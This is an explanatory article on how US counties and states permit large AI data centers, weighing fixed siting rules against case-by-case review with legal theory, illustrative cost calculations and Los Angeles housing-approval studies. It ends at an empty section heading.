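# Rules or discretionary review for siting large AI data centers

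## How a large data center gets permission to be built

In the United States, a company needs government permission to use land for a large data center. Some governments publish fixed requirements, such as a minimum distance from houses, and let their staff approve any project that meets them. Others weigh each project separately, usually with a public hearing and a vote. Many local governments have not settled on either approach. As late as 2025, their zoning codes, the laws that set how each piece of land may be used, often had no entry for data centers, according to *The Physical Footprint of Artificial Intelligence* (Nichols, 2025), a guide for planners. Planners in those places may treat a data center as a warehouse.

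### Size, in megawatts

The Congressional Research Service, in *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025), defines a data center as a physical facility that houses and runs large computer systems. Industry analysts call one "hyperscale" if it has at least 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet of space, a threshold that is low by current standards. Project Bolt, a proposal in Pennsylvania, could cover 700 acres with 18 buildings and cost $15 billion.

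Utilities and developers usually give a data center's size in megawatts, because floor area is a poor guide to the demands it places on its surroundings. A megawatt is a million watts, and it measures how fast a site draws electricity at a given moment. Nichols reports that older hyperscale sites typically connected at 20 to 50 megawatts, while utilities now receive requests of 300 to 1,000 megawatts for a single AI campus.

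To turn that rate into a yearly amount, multiply it by the 8,760 hours in a year:

300 megawatts × 8,760 hours = 2,628,000 megawatt-hours, or about 2.6 terawatt-hours.

The average American home used 10,457 kilowatt-hours in 2024, according to the EIA, the federal energy statistics agency. At full power in every hour of the year, the upper limit, the site would use as much electricity as roughly 251,000 homes. At an average of 80 percent of full power, it would use 2.1 terawatt-hours, as much as about 200,000 homes.

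In a hypothetical example, a developer proposes a 300-megawatt campus on 300 acres of farmland in a rural county, with a few houses along the road. That acreage is realistic, because figures Nichols cites show recent projects using 0.5 to 1.5 acres per megawatt, so a campus of this size could need 150 to 450 acres. If the computers use 180 of the 300 megawatts and cooling uses most of the rest, Nichols's ratios imply 900,000 to 2.2 million square feet of buildings.

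### The separate permissions

The invented campus would need more than the county's approval to operate. The Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026), a handout headed "No single agency approves a data center," goes through the local offices, state agencies and utilities involved. The table below follows that handout except in the row on tax relief, which uses Texas as its example and draws on *Texas zoning and land use for AI data centers*, a law student's guide on Compute Law Blog, and reporting by The Texas Tribune (2026).

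| Permission | Who grants it | What part the public has |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the land | City or county | A hearing for rezoning; generally none when staff apply existing requirements |
| Building and fire permits | Local building and fire officials | Generally no formal comment |
| Electricity supply and grid connection | The utility; the state utility commission for some large contracts | A public docket for contracts that reach the commission |
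| Water | An existing water supplier, or the state if the project needs new or changed water rights | A 20-day protest period on water-right applications |
| Wastewater and stormwater | The local sewer utility or the state water-quality agency | At least 30 days of comment on individual discharge permits; no separate notice for construction stormwater |
| Air emissions | State air agency | At least 30 days of comment on the draft permit |
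| Tax relief (Texas) | The state comptroller for sales tax; the city or county for property tax | County commissioners vote on property tax waivers |

Several of these reviews run at the same time, and each covers only part of the project. A data center of several hundred megawatts normally connects to the high-voltage transmission system, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the transmission provider then generally studies how the new load would affect the grid. For loads above 75 megawatts, Texas also requires the customer to show control of its site and put up financial security before the study starts. New transmission lines require a separate review, usually by a state commission.

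Even a data center that buys all its power from the grid can need an air permit, because data centers keep diesel generators for outages. Virginia had more than 660 data centers in November 2025, and its environment department listed 184 preconstruction air permits for them, the vast majority for backup engines. A developer who wants gas turbines as the main source of power faces a more demanding review. In Utah, some projects must first monitor the air at the site, which can add about a year.

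A developer can build without tax relief, but such relief is common. Gordon (2026), *Data centers are here, and more are coming*, an article for the planning advocacy group Smart Growth America, reports that at least 38 states offered tax breaks or other benefits to data centers as of April 2026.

State environmental agencies describe their role in data center projects as limited. MPCA's *Data centers* page, from Minnesota's pollution agency, states that the agency does not decide whether a project goes ahead. TDEC's *Data Centers*, from Tennessee's environment department, explains that the department reviews parts of a project but never approves the whole. Pennsylvania's environmental agency (DEP) has no authority over noise, appearance or traffic. Such an agency usually cannot act on a resident's complaint about noise from cooling fans.

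This is why the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) tells communities that local zoning is often their best, and sometimes their only, chance of real influence over a project. Stanford Law School's *Getting to Yes* (2026), written for developers' lawyers, identifies environmental and energy obligations as the most likely cause of a halt. They can both be right, because the land-use decision is where officials can ask whether the campus belongs on that farmland at all, but a campus with land-use approval still cannot go ahead without water. In Hood County, Texas, a local water board refused to supply an 862-acre project called Fort Spunky after the county had approved its concept plan. The county commissioners then withdrew the approval, and the developer sued.

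### By right, by special permit, by rezoning

The land-use decision itself can take three forms, and the invented campus would fare differently under each.

If the county's code lists data centers as a permitted use on the site, the project can get by-right approval. The developer files a site plan, and county staff check it against published requirements, such as a minimum distance of 200 feet from any house and a noise limit at the property line. If one building stands 150 feet from a house, staff send the plan back, but they have to approve it once the developer moves the building far enough away. Nobody votes, and there is usually no hearing. Staff can refuse a plan only if it fails a written requirement, so they can't reject the campus for using 2.6 terawatt-hours unless the county has written a requirement about electricity. Loudoun County, Virginia, used this kind of system for years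 before ending it in March 2025, as Murph (2026) recounts in *Data Center Boom*. Nichols objects that a campus drawing 100 megawatts or more can get its permit the same way a warehouse does, and that neighbors may first hear of it when construction begins.

Suppose instead that the code allows data centers on the site only by special permit (also called a special exception, special use permit or conditional use permit). The developer submits its plans and studies, staff review them, the county holds a hearing, and a board votes. In Atlanta, the city council reviews each project's plans for water consumption, energy efficiency and noise. In Brainerd, Minnesota, the planning commission decides, and the permit must address cooling noise and demand on utilities. McIntosh County, Georgia, began requiring special permits for data centers in November 2026 and made the hearing mandatory, according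 to *McIntosh County mandates special use permits for potential data centers* (Vimalanathan, 2026).

Discretionary review gives a board wider grounds for refusal. The invented county's code might require the campus to be "compatible with its surroundings", and the board would have to decide what that means for 300 acres of server halls beside a handful of houses. It could refuse the project or approve it on conditions that appear nowhere in the code, such as using a cooling system that recirculates its water or limiting generator tests to weekday afternoons. Two boards could reach different decisions on the same plans. Gordon lists inconsistent outcomes among the method's faults, along with the strain on local officials who must judge highly technical proposals without clear standards.

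The third possibility, and the most likely one for farmland, is that the code does not allow a data center there on any terms. The developer must then ask the county to rezone the land, which means changing the law that applies to it. In Utah, the planning commission must hold a hearing before a decision of this kind. The elected board generally has the final vote and the broadest grounds for its decision. It can refuse because it would rather keep the farmland, even if it finds nothing wrong with the project. Boards often approve rezonings. In its review of twelve states, UC Davis' *Landscapes in Crisis* describes a case in Lyon County, Nevada, where the planning commission voted unanimously in 2025 to approve the rezoning of more than 500 acres of agricultural land for a data center campus.

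State law may give neighbors extra influence over a rezoning. If the invented site lay inside a Texas city, the city would have to publish notice of the hearing at least 15 days ahead and write to owners within 200 feet at least 10 days ahead. If the owners of 20 percent of the affected land, or of the adjoining land within 200 feet, protested in writing, the rezoning would need the votes of three quarters of the council, according to Compute Law Blog. On a seven-member council, that means six votes instead of four. A rural site has so few landowners around it that one family could trigger this requirement.

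A single project may go through more than one of these procedures. *Data Center Zoning & Land Use Considerations*, from the builders' association Associated General Contractors (AGC), lists rezoning and special permits among the possible early steps before site plan approval. Rejecting a project doesn't always cancel earlier approvals for the same site. Commissioners in Palm Beach County, Florida, rejected a data center called Project Tango by 5 to 1 in July 2026, but an earlier approval for more than two million square feet of data center and warehouse space on the same land remained in force, as Hoffman (2026) reported in *Palm Beach County commissioners reject Project Tango*.

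### Who has the power to decide

All of this applies only if the county has the power to zone and has used it. Local governments in the United States get their powers from state law, so whether a county can zone depends on the state.

Most Texas counties have no general power to zone. The Texas Attorney General's *Opinion No. AC-0003* (2023), which concerned a county's attempt to pause solar farms, states that a county has only the powers that state law expressly grants or necessarily implies. Texas cities can zone, and San Marcos has used that power to ban data centers, as Ma (2026) reported in *San Marcos ban data centers, testing its local control*. So in most Texas counties, outside city limits, the invented campus would face no land-use vote. The county could enforce its road rules and, if the developer divided the land, check the new lots for streets, drainage and utility easements.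 Delta County, where a developer has an option on land for a 1,600-acre project, has published a notice telling residents that it can neither approve nor deny the project.

A 1999 state law gave Hood County, Texas, special authority, but sources disagree about how much. Compute Law Blog calls it broad zoning power, whereas The Texas Tribune describes a power to protect the watershed of Lake Granbury and the Brazos River. The narrower reading seems safer, since the county itself asked the state attorney general whether the law allowed it to halt development, and developers have gone to court over the law's use. Goldenstein (2026) reported in *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit* that Hill County, also in Texas, dropped a pause on data centers after a lawsuit and adopted a checklist of requirements for developers instead.

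Many counties in rural southeastern Ohio have no zoning code, so officials have little means of blocking a data center. Communities there can adopt zoning, and some are considering it. In *Live Free or Ban Data Centers*, a column for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Britschgi points out that a code that can stop a data center can also stop almost anything else. He quotes a resident who wants some protection but also likes being able to put up a fence without asking permission.

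Virginia counties control siting through their own ordinances and can change the approval method by a vote. Prince William County's board voted unanimously in September 2026 to end automatic approvals (Lewis, *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*). A state commission still approves the transmission lines that supply the data centers. States can also make the land-use decision themselves. Utah's Military Installation Development Authority, a state body, applies its own plans and standards in the areas it oversees, instead of the ordinary city or county process.

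The federal government has no general permit for data centers, but its agencies regulate particular parts of a project. A new nuclear plant needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a new interstate gas pipeline needs a certificate from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Filling a wetland requires a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers in most states. A campus on private farmland that buys its power from the grid and avoids wetlands might need no approval directly from a federal agency, although its state air and water permits would rest largely on federal statutes.

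### Why the method matters

The approval method determines how long a developer waits and how predictable the decision is. In Texas cities, zoning and land-use approval typically takes 3 to 12 months, according to an estimate cited by Compute Law Blog. Residents may get a hearing, or no say at all, on a nearby facility that runs day and night, and they also stand to gain or lose tax revenue. When commissioners in Stokes County, North Carolina, cleared the way for a large data center in September 2026, every resident who spoke just before the vote opposed it, while the commissioners in favor pointed to millions of dollars in possible new revenue, as Laissle (2026) reported in *Stokes County votes clear the way for massive, controversial data center*. The method also matters to people who care where AI capacity is located, because developers can take a project elsewhere, and in Texas they increasingly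 choose land outside city limits. Higher levels of government have begun to contest the decision for similar reasons. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026) contrasts Box Elder County, Utah, where commissioners cited national security when they advanced a 40,000-acre project over local protests, with New York, where the governor temporarily stopped new construction statewide.

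## Choosing between a fixed rule and a case-by-case decision

The choice between by-right approval and discretionary review is one case of an older question in legal theory, whether to use rules or standards. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before any case arises, as with "at least 200 feet from any house." A standard, such as "compatible with its surroundings," is a general instruction whose specific meaning officials decide case by case. By-right approval uses rules, while special permits rely largely on standards.

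### Certainty against fit

*Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (Kennedy 1976) collects the arguments that lawyers had been making for and against fixed rules since the nineteenth-century German jurist Rudolph von Ihering. Rules make it harder for officials to decide on hidden and improper grounds, from political bias to corruption. They also let people know in advance when the government will step in, so they can plan around it.

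The drawback of a fixed rule is that it fits its purpose less closely. Kennedy's example is a law that lets people make binding contracts only from the age of 21, because immature people lack judgment. It excludes some mature 20-year-olds and includes some immature adults. A distance requirement for data centers has the same defect. A quiet storage building 150 feet from a house fails a 200-foot rule, while a yard of diesel generators at 210 feet passes. A county that adopts the rule anyway assumes that these errors will do less harm than the errors and biases of a board that judges each layout.

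One fix is to write more rules, with separate distances for generators, cooling equipment and substations, but Kennedy warns that this brings back some of the uncertainty because people then argue about which rule covers their case. A developer and a neighbor could spend months disputing whether a gas turbine that runs only at peak hours counts as a backup generator.

### Kaplow's cost argument

Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, treated the precision of a law as a matter of minimizing costs. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, gave the economic argument its best-known form. He distinguished rules from standards by when someone works out what the law requires, such as how close a data center may be to its neighbors. With a rule, lawmakers do that work before anyone acts, while a standard leaves it to an official or a judge afterwards.

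He argues that rules cost more to write, because lawmakers must investigate the subject in advance, including situations that may never occur. Standards cost more to use, because officials must investigate each case and the people affected must pay for advice on what the officials will probably decide. Lawmakers pay for a rule's research once, but officials repeat much of the research for a standard in every case, so the argument for a rule gets stronger the more often a question comes up. The cases must also be similar, since a noise study for one kind of cooling system may not help with another.

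Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily learn what it requires. If the county publishes a noise limit, the developer can order quieter fans at the design stage. If the code only requires the campus to be "compatible with its surroundings", the developer has to guess what that means and may not learn until the hearing that it guessed wrong.

A developer learns the board's decision on a permit before construction. Kaplow's analysis, by contrast, centers on people who act first and learn what the standard requires later, as a driver does when a court decides whether a speed was reasonable. A developer that misjudges what the board will approve loses the time and money it spent on land options and studies, but not a finished campus. That weakens one argument against discretionary review, though the developer can still lose a lot of money before the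 vote.

Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex laws. Much of the complaint that rules fit badly is about simple rules, so comparing a crude rule with a careful hearing understates how well a rule can fit. The county could set the distance by a formula that accounts for terrain, the number of generators and the noise each one makes. The formula would still be a rule, and it would fit individual sites better than a flat 200 feet, but it would cost more to write and check.

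### The break-even calculation

The trade-off fits into one formula, which applies to either method:

Total cost = cost of writing + number of projects × (cost of applying + expected mistakes)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a fixed rule costs $600,000 to write, then $20,000 per project to apply, with an expected cost of mistakes of $150,000 per project. Discretionary review costs $100,000 to set up, then $200,000 per project to carry out, with an expected cost of mistakes of $50,000 per project. A mistake means approving a harmful project, refusing a good one or attaching the wrong conditions, and its expected cost is its cost multiplied by its probability.

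Each project thus costs $170,000 under the rule and $250,000 under review, a saving of $80,000. The rule costs $500,000 more to set up, so it becomes cheaper overall from the seventh project (500,000 ÷ 80,000 = 6.25).

| Invented situation | Fixed rule | Discretionary review | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One county, 2 projects | $940,000 | $600,000 | Review, by $340,000 |
| 6 projects | $1.62 million | $1.60 million | Review, by $20,000 |
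| 7 projects | $1.79 million | $1.85 million | Rule, by $60,000 |
| 10 projects, one complete rewrite | $2.9 million | $2.6 million | Review, by $300,000 |
| A state, 200 projects | $34.6 million | $50.1 million | Rule, by $15.5 million |
| A state, 200 projects, ten versions of the rule | $40.0 million | $50.1 million | Rule, by $10.1 million |

Based on these figures, a county that expects only the 300-megawatt campus and perhaps one more like it should review each project individually. A state with two hundred projects should write a rule, even if a statewide rule costs $6 million to write instead of $600,000. Two hundred is realistic, since Virginia already has more than 600.

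The county could also copy a rule that the state or a neighbor has already written. If adopting the copy costs $50,000, the rule is cheaper than case-by-case review even for two projects, as long as mistakes are expected to cost less than $255,000 per project. A borrowed rule will probably produce more mistakes than one written for local conditions, but it can produce quite a few and still be cheaper.

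New technology changes the result by shortening a rule's useful life. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which draws on Kaplow, argues that clarity in advance is a rule's greatest strength but becomes a liability when conditions change fast, because rulemaking is too costly to keep repeating. Under the formula, if the county must pay the full $600,000 for each new version, every version has to cover more than 7.5 projects on average to be worth writing. In a county with one application a year and a new generation of cooling equipment every three years, each version would cover only about three. A state with twenty applications a year would pass the threshold, although an outdated requirement could do damage before anyone replaced it. Officials can also reduce the cost of rewriting rules by limiting noise at the property line instead of specifying a type of fan, because a noise limit stays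 relevant when the equipment changes.

The calculation is most sensitive to the expected cost of mistakes under the rule, which is also the number officials know least about. An expected cost of $150,000 per project could represent a 1 percent chance of a $15 million mistake. If the true chance were 2 percent, each project would cost $320,000 under the rule and $250,000 under review, so the rule would never become cheaper. A few campuses provide too little evidence to tell a 1 percent risk from a 2 percent risk. A county should therefore treat the break-even point at the seventh project as an illustration of the method, not as a threshold to adopt.

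The comparison also depends on whose costs the county counts. If it counts only its own budget and ignores mistakes because neighbors or developers bear most of their cost, the rule is cheaper from the third project. Kaplow includes the costs to people who must follow the law. Suppose each developer spends $420,000 more on lawyers and studies under review than under the rule. With that amount included, the two methods cost the same for a single project, and the rule is cheaper from the second.

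Review may get cheaper with practice. Kennedy observes that decisions under a standard often produce narrow rules, and a county board that required recirculating cooling for one campus will probably start from that condition with the next. If this experience cut the cost of each review from $200,000 to $120,000, each project would cost the same under both methods, and no later savings would offset the higher cost of writing the rule. But Kennedy also notes that these narrow rules may depend so closely on the facts of one case that they settle little in the next.

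### Costs and benefits outside the formula

The formula works only if people agree on what counts as a mistake, and in siting disputes they often don't. One resident thinks any campus on good farmland is a mistake, while another thinks it is a mistake to stop a farmer from selling. Kennedy raises a related objection to economic reasoning about legal form in general. He argues that people, and even one person at different times, hold irreconcilable views of how much individuals owe each other, and that no neutral calculation can settle the matter. He associates a preference for firm rules with individualism and for flexible standards with altruism. He draws on contract law and other private disputes, so that association may not apply to zoning. His objection still applies, because a county cannot put a figure on mistakes until it decides what it wants the land to be.

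Predictability is easier to value. Suppose a developer spends $10 million per application on land options and studies before a decision. If half of such applications succeed, it spends an average of $20 million for every campus approved. If nine in ten succeed, it spends about $11 million. Delays add to this cost, and researchers have measured them for housing, wind and solar projects.

A published rule is less secure than it looks, though. *Four Maxims for Research on Land Use Controls* (Fischel 1990) notes that no one has a vested right, meaning a legally protected claim, in a particular zoning ordinance. If a builder finds a site where the code permits an unpopular project, the community can pause development while it changes the code. Prince William County's recent vote to end automatic approvals shows how quickly a board can withdraw the certainty of by-right approval. That certainty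 is weakest for a campus built in phases over ten years, unless state law protects the later phases.

Rules treat equal cases equally, at least on paper. A required distance of 200 feet protects a tenant as well as it protects a retired lawyer who knows the commissioners. But people have to know about a rule to use it. Kennedy reports a traditional argument that rules alert potential victims to look after themselves. A buyer who knows that the law offers no refund, for example, will inspect the goods. Similarly, a family could read the zoning map before buying a house and see that data centers are allowed in the field next door. Kennedy also reports the reply that most people do not arrange their lives around legal rules and learn about them only when something has gone wrong. That reply is convincing here because few families read a zoning code, while a data center developer employs people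 to do it.

Skilled parties can also exploit a rule's exact wording. Kennedy describes the "bad man" who obeys the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. If the county requires a hearing at 100 megawatts, a developer could file its 300-megawatt campus as four projects of 75. A vague standard is harder to evade this way. The usual counterargument is that vagueness deters good conduct as well as bad. This applies strongly to siting, because a developer with a quiet, water-efficient design may not want to risk review by an unpredictable board.

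Lobbying happens under both methods but at different times. Under discretionary review, a developer has to win over officials and residents for each project, and the neighbors know which site would be affected. Under a rule, lobbying matters most while officials are drafting the text. A company that expects to build in twenty counties has good reason to send engineers and lawyers to a drafting session about noise limits, while a homeowner has little reason to attend when nobody has proposed anything nearby. A county can therefore end up with a rule that is applied neutrally but whose terms favor developers. Officials who want a balanced rule have to seek out the future neighbors, or somebody who can speak for them, before there is a project to object to.

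### The case for making deals

A board that can refuse a data center campus can ask the developer for quieter fans or a new road in return for approval. A county that approves by right has little to bargain with, because its staff cannot turn down a campus that meets the requirements.

Economists have defended such bargains as efficient. According to *Planning an Affordable City* (Hills and Schleicher 2015), William Fischel and Robert Nelson argued that parcel-by-parcel negotiations between developers and neighbors lead to sensible control of the harm that new buildings cause. Suppose noise from the campus would do $2 million of damage to nearby homes and better fans would cost $500,000. A board can require the fans even if nobody thought of them when writing the code.

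Carol Rose, a law professor at Yale, defended case-by-case dealing on political grounds in *Planning and Dealing* (1983). In Hills and Schleicher's summary, she argued that a binding plan prevents the give-and-take of local democracy by prohibiting bargains between politicians and developers. The Cato Institute's *Can Planning Deregulate Land Use* places her among the academics who saw little justification for ranking general plans above decisions on single parcels. Her position is appealing in a county whose code was written before anyone imagined a 300-megawatt computing campus. The officials who wrote that code never considered such a project, so applying it mechanically would not carry out a decision they had made.

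Hills and Schleicher disagree with her. They argue that bargaining over each lot makes it expensive for an outsider to find out what it can build. Outsiders have to hire well-connected "fixers". Many never apply, and a small group of insiders gets the business. Bargaining also lets each council member block projects in their own district. The members may all agree that the city needs more housing, yet each resists it locally for fear of getting more than a fair share.

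The argument is about housing in expensive cities, and only part of it applies to data centers. A company planning a campus of several hundred megawatts can afford local lawyers, so the cost of information is less likely to keep it out, though it might keep out a smaller competitor. The argument about districts applies better, because every county in a state may accept that the country needs more computing capacity and still prefer that a neighboring county host it.

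As a remedy, Hills and Schleicher propose binding plans that cover a whole city at once, so that each district accepts some building in exchange for the others doing the same. A state could try this with data centers by designating suitable areas in several counties together. But experience with binding plans is discouraging. According to the Cato Institute article, state courts in Oregon and a few other places overturned zoning changes that conflicted with a local plan, but usually enforced plans only to stop development. A Cato Institute reply to Hills and Schleicher adds that most jurisdictions do not make master plans legally enforceable. An official map of data center areas would give a developer little assurance unless the legislature made it hard to amend.

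Deals have practical weaknesses too. The developer knows what a different cooling system would cost, and the board usually does not, so the developer can claim it cannot afford a condition or agree to one it had already budgeted for. Some courts also refuse to uphold a rezoning that a local government promised in return for concessions, known as contract zoning. In *Chung v. Sarasota County* (1996), a Florida appeals court threw out a settlement between a county and a landowner because the county had bargained away its regulatory power.

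### Can the developer simply leave?

Discretion gives a county the power to demand too much in exchange for permission to build. Vicki Been's 1991 article "'Exit' as a Constraint on Land Use Exactions" examines whether competition for development could restrain such demands, which are called exactions. In theory, a local government that asks for too much will lose projects to its neighbors.

This restraint may be weak for ordinary home builders. A course outline from NYU Law describes them as mostly small, local companies that borrow heavily, for whom delay can be as damaging as refusal. If they leave, they lose their political contacts and local knowledge. They are also reluctant to sue a government whose approval they will need again.

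Large data center developers are more mobile, since they work nationally and can compare sites in several states. Their mobility is limited because few sites can soon get the large supply of electricity they need. Developers also become less mobile as a project advances. Suppose the best alternative to the invented county would cost the developer $40 million more. At the start, the county can demand benefits worth up to $40 million before the developer does better by leaving. A year later, the developer has spent $15 million on studies and deposits that it cannot recover and would have to spend again elsewhere. The county can now demand up to $55 million, assuming that the campus would still be profitable at that price.

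The freedom to leave protects a developer best before it commits money, but many conditions emerge only at the end of a review. A county that exploits this timing may do well once, but later developers may then ask for a signed agreement before they spend anything, or stay away.

The same freedom can also lead counties to ask for too little. If five counties want the tax revenue and one developer is choosing among them, each has reason to drop even a demand that would only cover its costs. The tax breaks that most states offer data centers suggest that many governments believe developers could go elsewhere. The family beside the site has no comparable option, since the campus may lower the price they can get for their house. Competition between counties can restrain excessive demands on the developer, but it doesn't ensure fair terms for the neighbors.

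### Mixed designs

Few governments need to choose one method for every project. The cost formula favors dividing projects by size, with a rule for the common small ones and discretionary review for the rare large ones. If 190 of the two hundred projects in the earlier state example are ordinary buildings with expected mistakes of $50,000 each under the rule, and the other ten are huge campuses with expected mistakes of $2.05 million each, the average is still $150,000 and a rule for everything still costs $34.6 million. Sending only the ten campuses to review cuts the total to $16.5 million if review reduces their expected mistakes to $50,000 each. If review reduces them only to $1 million each, the total is $26 million, still well below the cost of either method alone.

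A developer could stay under the threshold by filing one campus as several projects. To prevent this, the code can count all phases on adjoining land, or under common ownership, as a single project. It can also measure size by the electrical capacity the developer has requested from the utility, which is harder to disguise than floor area.

A county can instead publish fixed requirements and hold a hearing only when a developer wants an exception. For example, staff could approve any campus that keeps 200 feet from every house, while a developer who wants to build at 150 feet would have to persuade a board. Most developers will move the building if that costs less than the delay, so the board spends its time on sites where the requirement fits badly. Exceptions could become routine, as they have before in American zoning. Hills and Schleicher recount how cities drew their early zoning maps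 around existing buildings and then considered landowners' requests for changes one at a time. The county can guard against this by making the developer prove a hardship specific to the site and by publishing how many exceptions it grants.

A county can keep some of its bargaining power by publishing a price. Hills and Schleicher propose fixed prices, set in the zoning ordinance, for additional building rights. A data center version might permit 100 megawatts by right and charge $10,000 for each megawatt above that. The invented campus would pay $2 million, and its developer would know this before buying the land. The county could not ask for more from a very profitable project, but it would no longer have to guess how much each developer can afford. A price works better for burdens that money can repair, such as worn roads, than for a shortage of water.

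A county that keeps discretionary review can limit the grounds for refusal and the time allowed for review. The code might let the board refuse a campus only because of noise, water supply, traffic or the loss of designated farmland, and require written findings on whichever ground it uses. Applicants would then know part of the standard in advance, which lowers the cost of preparing an application. But the board could not refuse for a reason nobody anticipated, so a county facing unfamiliar technology may want to let the board refuse for a serious harm the code does not list, if a larger majority votes to do so.

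A deadline works only if missing it has a consequence. Automatic approval puts the most pressure on the board, but it also rewards a developer who withholds information until time runs out. The county can address this by starting the clock only once staff certify that the application is complete, and by giving staff a short deadline so that certification does not become a second, unlimited review.

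## What housing, wind and solar projects show about discretionary approval

Large data centers are still too few and too new for researchers to measure the burden of discretionary review reliably. Researchers know more about its effects on apartment buildings in Los Angeles and wind farms, and figures from those projects can replace some of the guesses in a break-even calculation.

Discretionary review can lengthen the average wait, make the wait or the decision harder to predict, and reduce the number of projects, because boards refuse some and developers abandon others or never propose them. People often treat these effects as one, but delay and uncertainty can occur separately. A board that took exactly 18 months over every application and approved them all would cause delay without uncertainty, while one that answered within a month but rejected half its applicants would cause a lot of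 uncertainty and hardly any delay.

### Delay

By-right projects are usually smaller than discretionary ones, so a difference in their waiting times may reflect size rather than procedure. Starting in 2017, the Transit Oriented Communities program in Los Angeles raised the size at which apartment buildings near transit needed discretionary review. This allowed a fairer comparison, because some large projects could then get by-right approval while others of the same size still went to review. Manville, Monkkonen and colleagues (2022), in *Does Discretion Delay Development?*, compared about 350 projects that received permits between January 2018 and March 2020. After adjusting for project and neighborhood characteristics, they found that by-right projects got their permits 28 percent faster.

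The project counts below come from the American Planning Association's *Discretionary vs. By-Right Approval*, a summary of the study. The median times come from *By Transit, By-Right* (Manville, Gray and Phillips, 2022), an earlier policy brief on the same research.

| Los Angeles apartment projects | Number | Median days to approval |
|---|---|---|
| By-right, in the transit program | 40 | 434 |
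| Discretionary, in the transit program | 50 | 487 |
| By-right, outside the program | 84 | 492 |
| Discretionary, outside the program | 178 | 731 |

Outside the program, the median wait was 239 days longer under discretionary review than under by-right approval. Inside it, where by-right and discretionary projects are more alike in size, the gap was only 53 days, so differences between the projects probably explain part of the larger gap. But the program also streamlined review for many discretionary projects, so 53 days probably understates the delay from an ordinary review. Streamlined discretionary projects waited about as long as by-right projects outside the program. This suggests that a county could narrow what its board considers, keep the board's vote, and still gain much of the speed of by-right approval.

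The comparison is imperfect because an awkward site may require an exception that sends the project to review, and may also slow the permit itself. Manville and colleagues acknowledge some selection bias of this kind. One of them, Nolan Gray, is also research director of California YIMBY, which campaigns for more homebuilding and discloses the connection in *Time is Money, and Money is Housing*.

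In *Development Approval Timelines, Approval Uncertainty, and New Housing Supply*, Gabriel and Kung (2024) used a larger sample of 2,677 apartment projects that Los Angeles permitted between January 2010 and November 2022. They measured approval time from the first application to the building permit. One 51-unit building in South Los Angeles, for example, spent 465 days in approval and another 1,260 days in construction. The average project spent 652 days in approval. By-right projects spent 197 fewer days in approval than discretionary ones, after adjustments for size, type and the reviews each project needed.

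The researchers rely only on those adjustments to address the selection problem, and they caution that their model does not establish cause and effect. If developers use the by-right process for their simplest buildings for reasons the city does not record, the estimate of 197 days is too high. The Los Angeles Business Council Institute paid for part of the research.

### Uncertainty

By-right approval was also more predictable. According to the American Planning Association, the standard deviation of waiting times, a measure of their spread around the average, was 196 days smaller for by-right projects outside the transit program and 56 days smaller inside it.

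Much of the variation in how long projects take is hard to foresee. Gabriel and Kung found that a project's recorded characteristics explained only about a quarter of the variation in total development time. Even after they accounted for those characteristics, approval times had a standard deviation of 378 days. A developer who expects the average wait of 652 days should not be surprised to wait more than 1,000. Developers can also lengthen the wait, for example by stopping to look for a loan, so city officials don't cause all of this variation.

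In Gabriel and Kung's model, a developer judges a project roughly as follows:

Value of starting = expected present value − (dislike of risk × variance of present value)

A longer average wait lowers the first term, because money that arrives later is worth less today. A wider spread of possible waits raises the second term. The model predicts that either change will lead developers to start fewer buildings.

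Long waits and unpredictable waits have quite different effects on projects that developers have already started. Gabriel and Kung simulated how many more homes builders would have finished by November 2022 if approvals had been faster or more predictable. Cutting the average wait by a quarter added 10.3 percent, while cutting the unpredictable part by a quarter added only 2.2 percent. Narrowing the spread of waits without changing the average makes some projects finish sooner and others later, so much of the gain cancels out. Predictability matters more earlier, when a developer is still deciding whether to build.

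*How Costly Is Permitting in Housing Development?* (Soltas and Gruber, 2026) measures what developers will pay to skip the permitting process. Some landowners in Los Angeles County obtain every permit for a planned building and then sell the land and the permits together. Soltas and Gruber collected listings for 95,724 parcels from 1995 to 2024, of which 5,092 appeared both with and without permits. They compared price changes on parcels that gained permits with those on parcels that did not. Approval raised the price of vacant land by 50 percent on average. For the average property, it was worth $48 per square foot of land.

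This method follows the same parcel over time, so a permanently better location cannot explain the premium. At standard discount rates, much of the premium reflects the wait, and the rest reflects the money and effort that permits require. The $48 premium covers any discretionary review as well as the technical building permit, which by-right projects also need, so the share due to discretion is unknown.

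### Fewer projects

The two studies of approval times include only projects that got permits, so they leave out projects that the city refused. They also leave out buildings that developers made smaller to avoid review. Los Angeles requires a planning review for projects of 50 or more homes, so a developer with room for 60 has a reason to propose 49, and the 11 homes not proposed are missing from every count of delayed housing. Soltas and Gruber also cite surveys in which California planners reported that developers often abandon proposals during review.

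Gabriel and Kung approached the missing projects indirectly. For each of the city's 15 council districts, they compared the number of new projects with how long recent approvals there had taken and how much they had varied. They estimate that a 25 percent cut in the average wait goes with 11.4 percent more project starts, and a 25 percent cut in variability with 8.5 percent more. Adding the faster completion of projects already under way, they put the total gain at 33 percent more homes. (Multiplying their two published effects, as they describe, gives about 35 percent.)

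This is the least certain of their results. They adjusted for each district's council member, income, unemployment and education, but growing opposition to construction among a district's residents could both slow approvals and reduce proposals. They also note that opponents who can no longer delay approval might find ways to delay construction instead.

Soltas and Gruber estimate that, among similar proposed buildings, advance approval raised the share completed within four years of the site's purchase by about 10 percentage points, from about 35 percent. This gain remained when they changed their statistical adjustments. The estimated effect on whether a building was ever finished depended more on those adjustments, so advance approval may only have sped up some projects that would have been finished anyway.

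In late 2022, Los Angeles created a fast track for apartment buildings in which every unit is affordable housing, cutting approval from about a year to 60 days. Developers proposed roughly 42,300 units and the city approved about 31,700, according to Business Report's *How one US metropolis is tackling the lack of affordable housing*. That was more than double the number approved in the previous three years. But only 23 percent of the approved units had building permits, CRE Daily's *Los Angeles ED 1 Streamlining Delivers Few Permitted Units* reported, using figures from the mayor's office. Developers still had to find financing and cover construction costs. Faster approval attracted applications, but a government that measures success by approvals will overestimate how much housing gets built.

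### Who speaks at hearings

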